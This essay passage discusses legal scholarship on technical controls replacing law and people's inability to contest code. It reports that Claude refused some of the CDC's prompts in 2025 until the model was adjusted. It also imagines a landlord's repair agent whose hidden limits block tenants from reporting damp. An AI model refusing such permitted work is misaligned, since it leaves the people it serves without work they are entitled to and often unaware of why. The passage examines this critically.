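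Some legal scholars worry that technical limits may last too long. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) discusses Roger Brownsword's example of golf carts that satellite navigation keeps on a fixed path. In Brownsword's view, such a control replaces a rule about what drivers ought to do with a limit on what they can do. A driver who thinks the path is in the wrong place can't leave it and defend the decision afterwards.

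Mireille Hildebrandt, whose work Ződi and Bódig also discuss, points out that written law has to be interpreted, so people can dispute its meaning. Code takes effect without interpretation, so she wants designers to build in ways to contest it. Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms* that people often don't notice that a design is regulating them, so they may never think to object.

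A limit on an agent also limits the people who use it. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The agency could see the refusals and knew whom to contact. A tenant whose landlord uses an agent to handle repairs might not see a refusal or know whom to contact. If the agent has no tool for reporting damp, the tenant may see only a form without that option and never learn that someone decided to leave it out.

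Ződi and Bódig think predictions that code will replace law are exaggerated. They expect a "dynamic balance", in which law and technical controls keep adjusting to each other. Copy protection fits this description well, since users broke the locks, legislators gave the locks legal protection, and officials then made exceptions. The military dispute may be an early stage of a similar process. Judges have begun to decide how procurement law applies to a supplier's restrictions on its model.

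However, Ződi and Bódig set aside the risks to freedom and autonomy, so their argument is a better answer to the claim that code will replace law than to the worry that people can't challenge code. The adjustments in both cases also happened because film studios, a government department and a very valuable company could afford to fight over them. The tenant would need something simpler, such as a rule requiring the landlord to say what the agent can't do and to provide a person who can.
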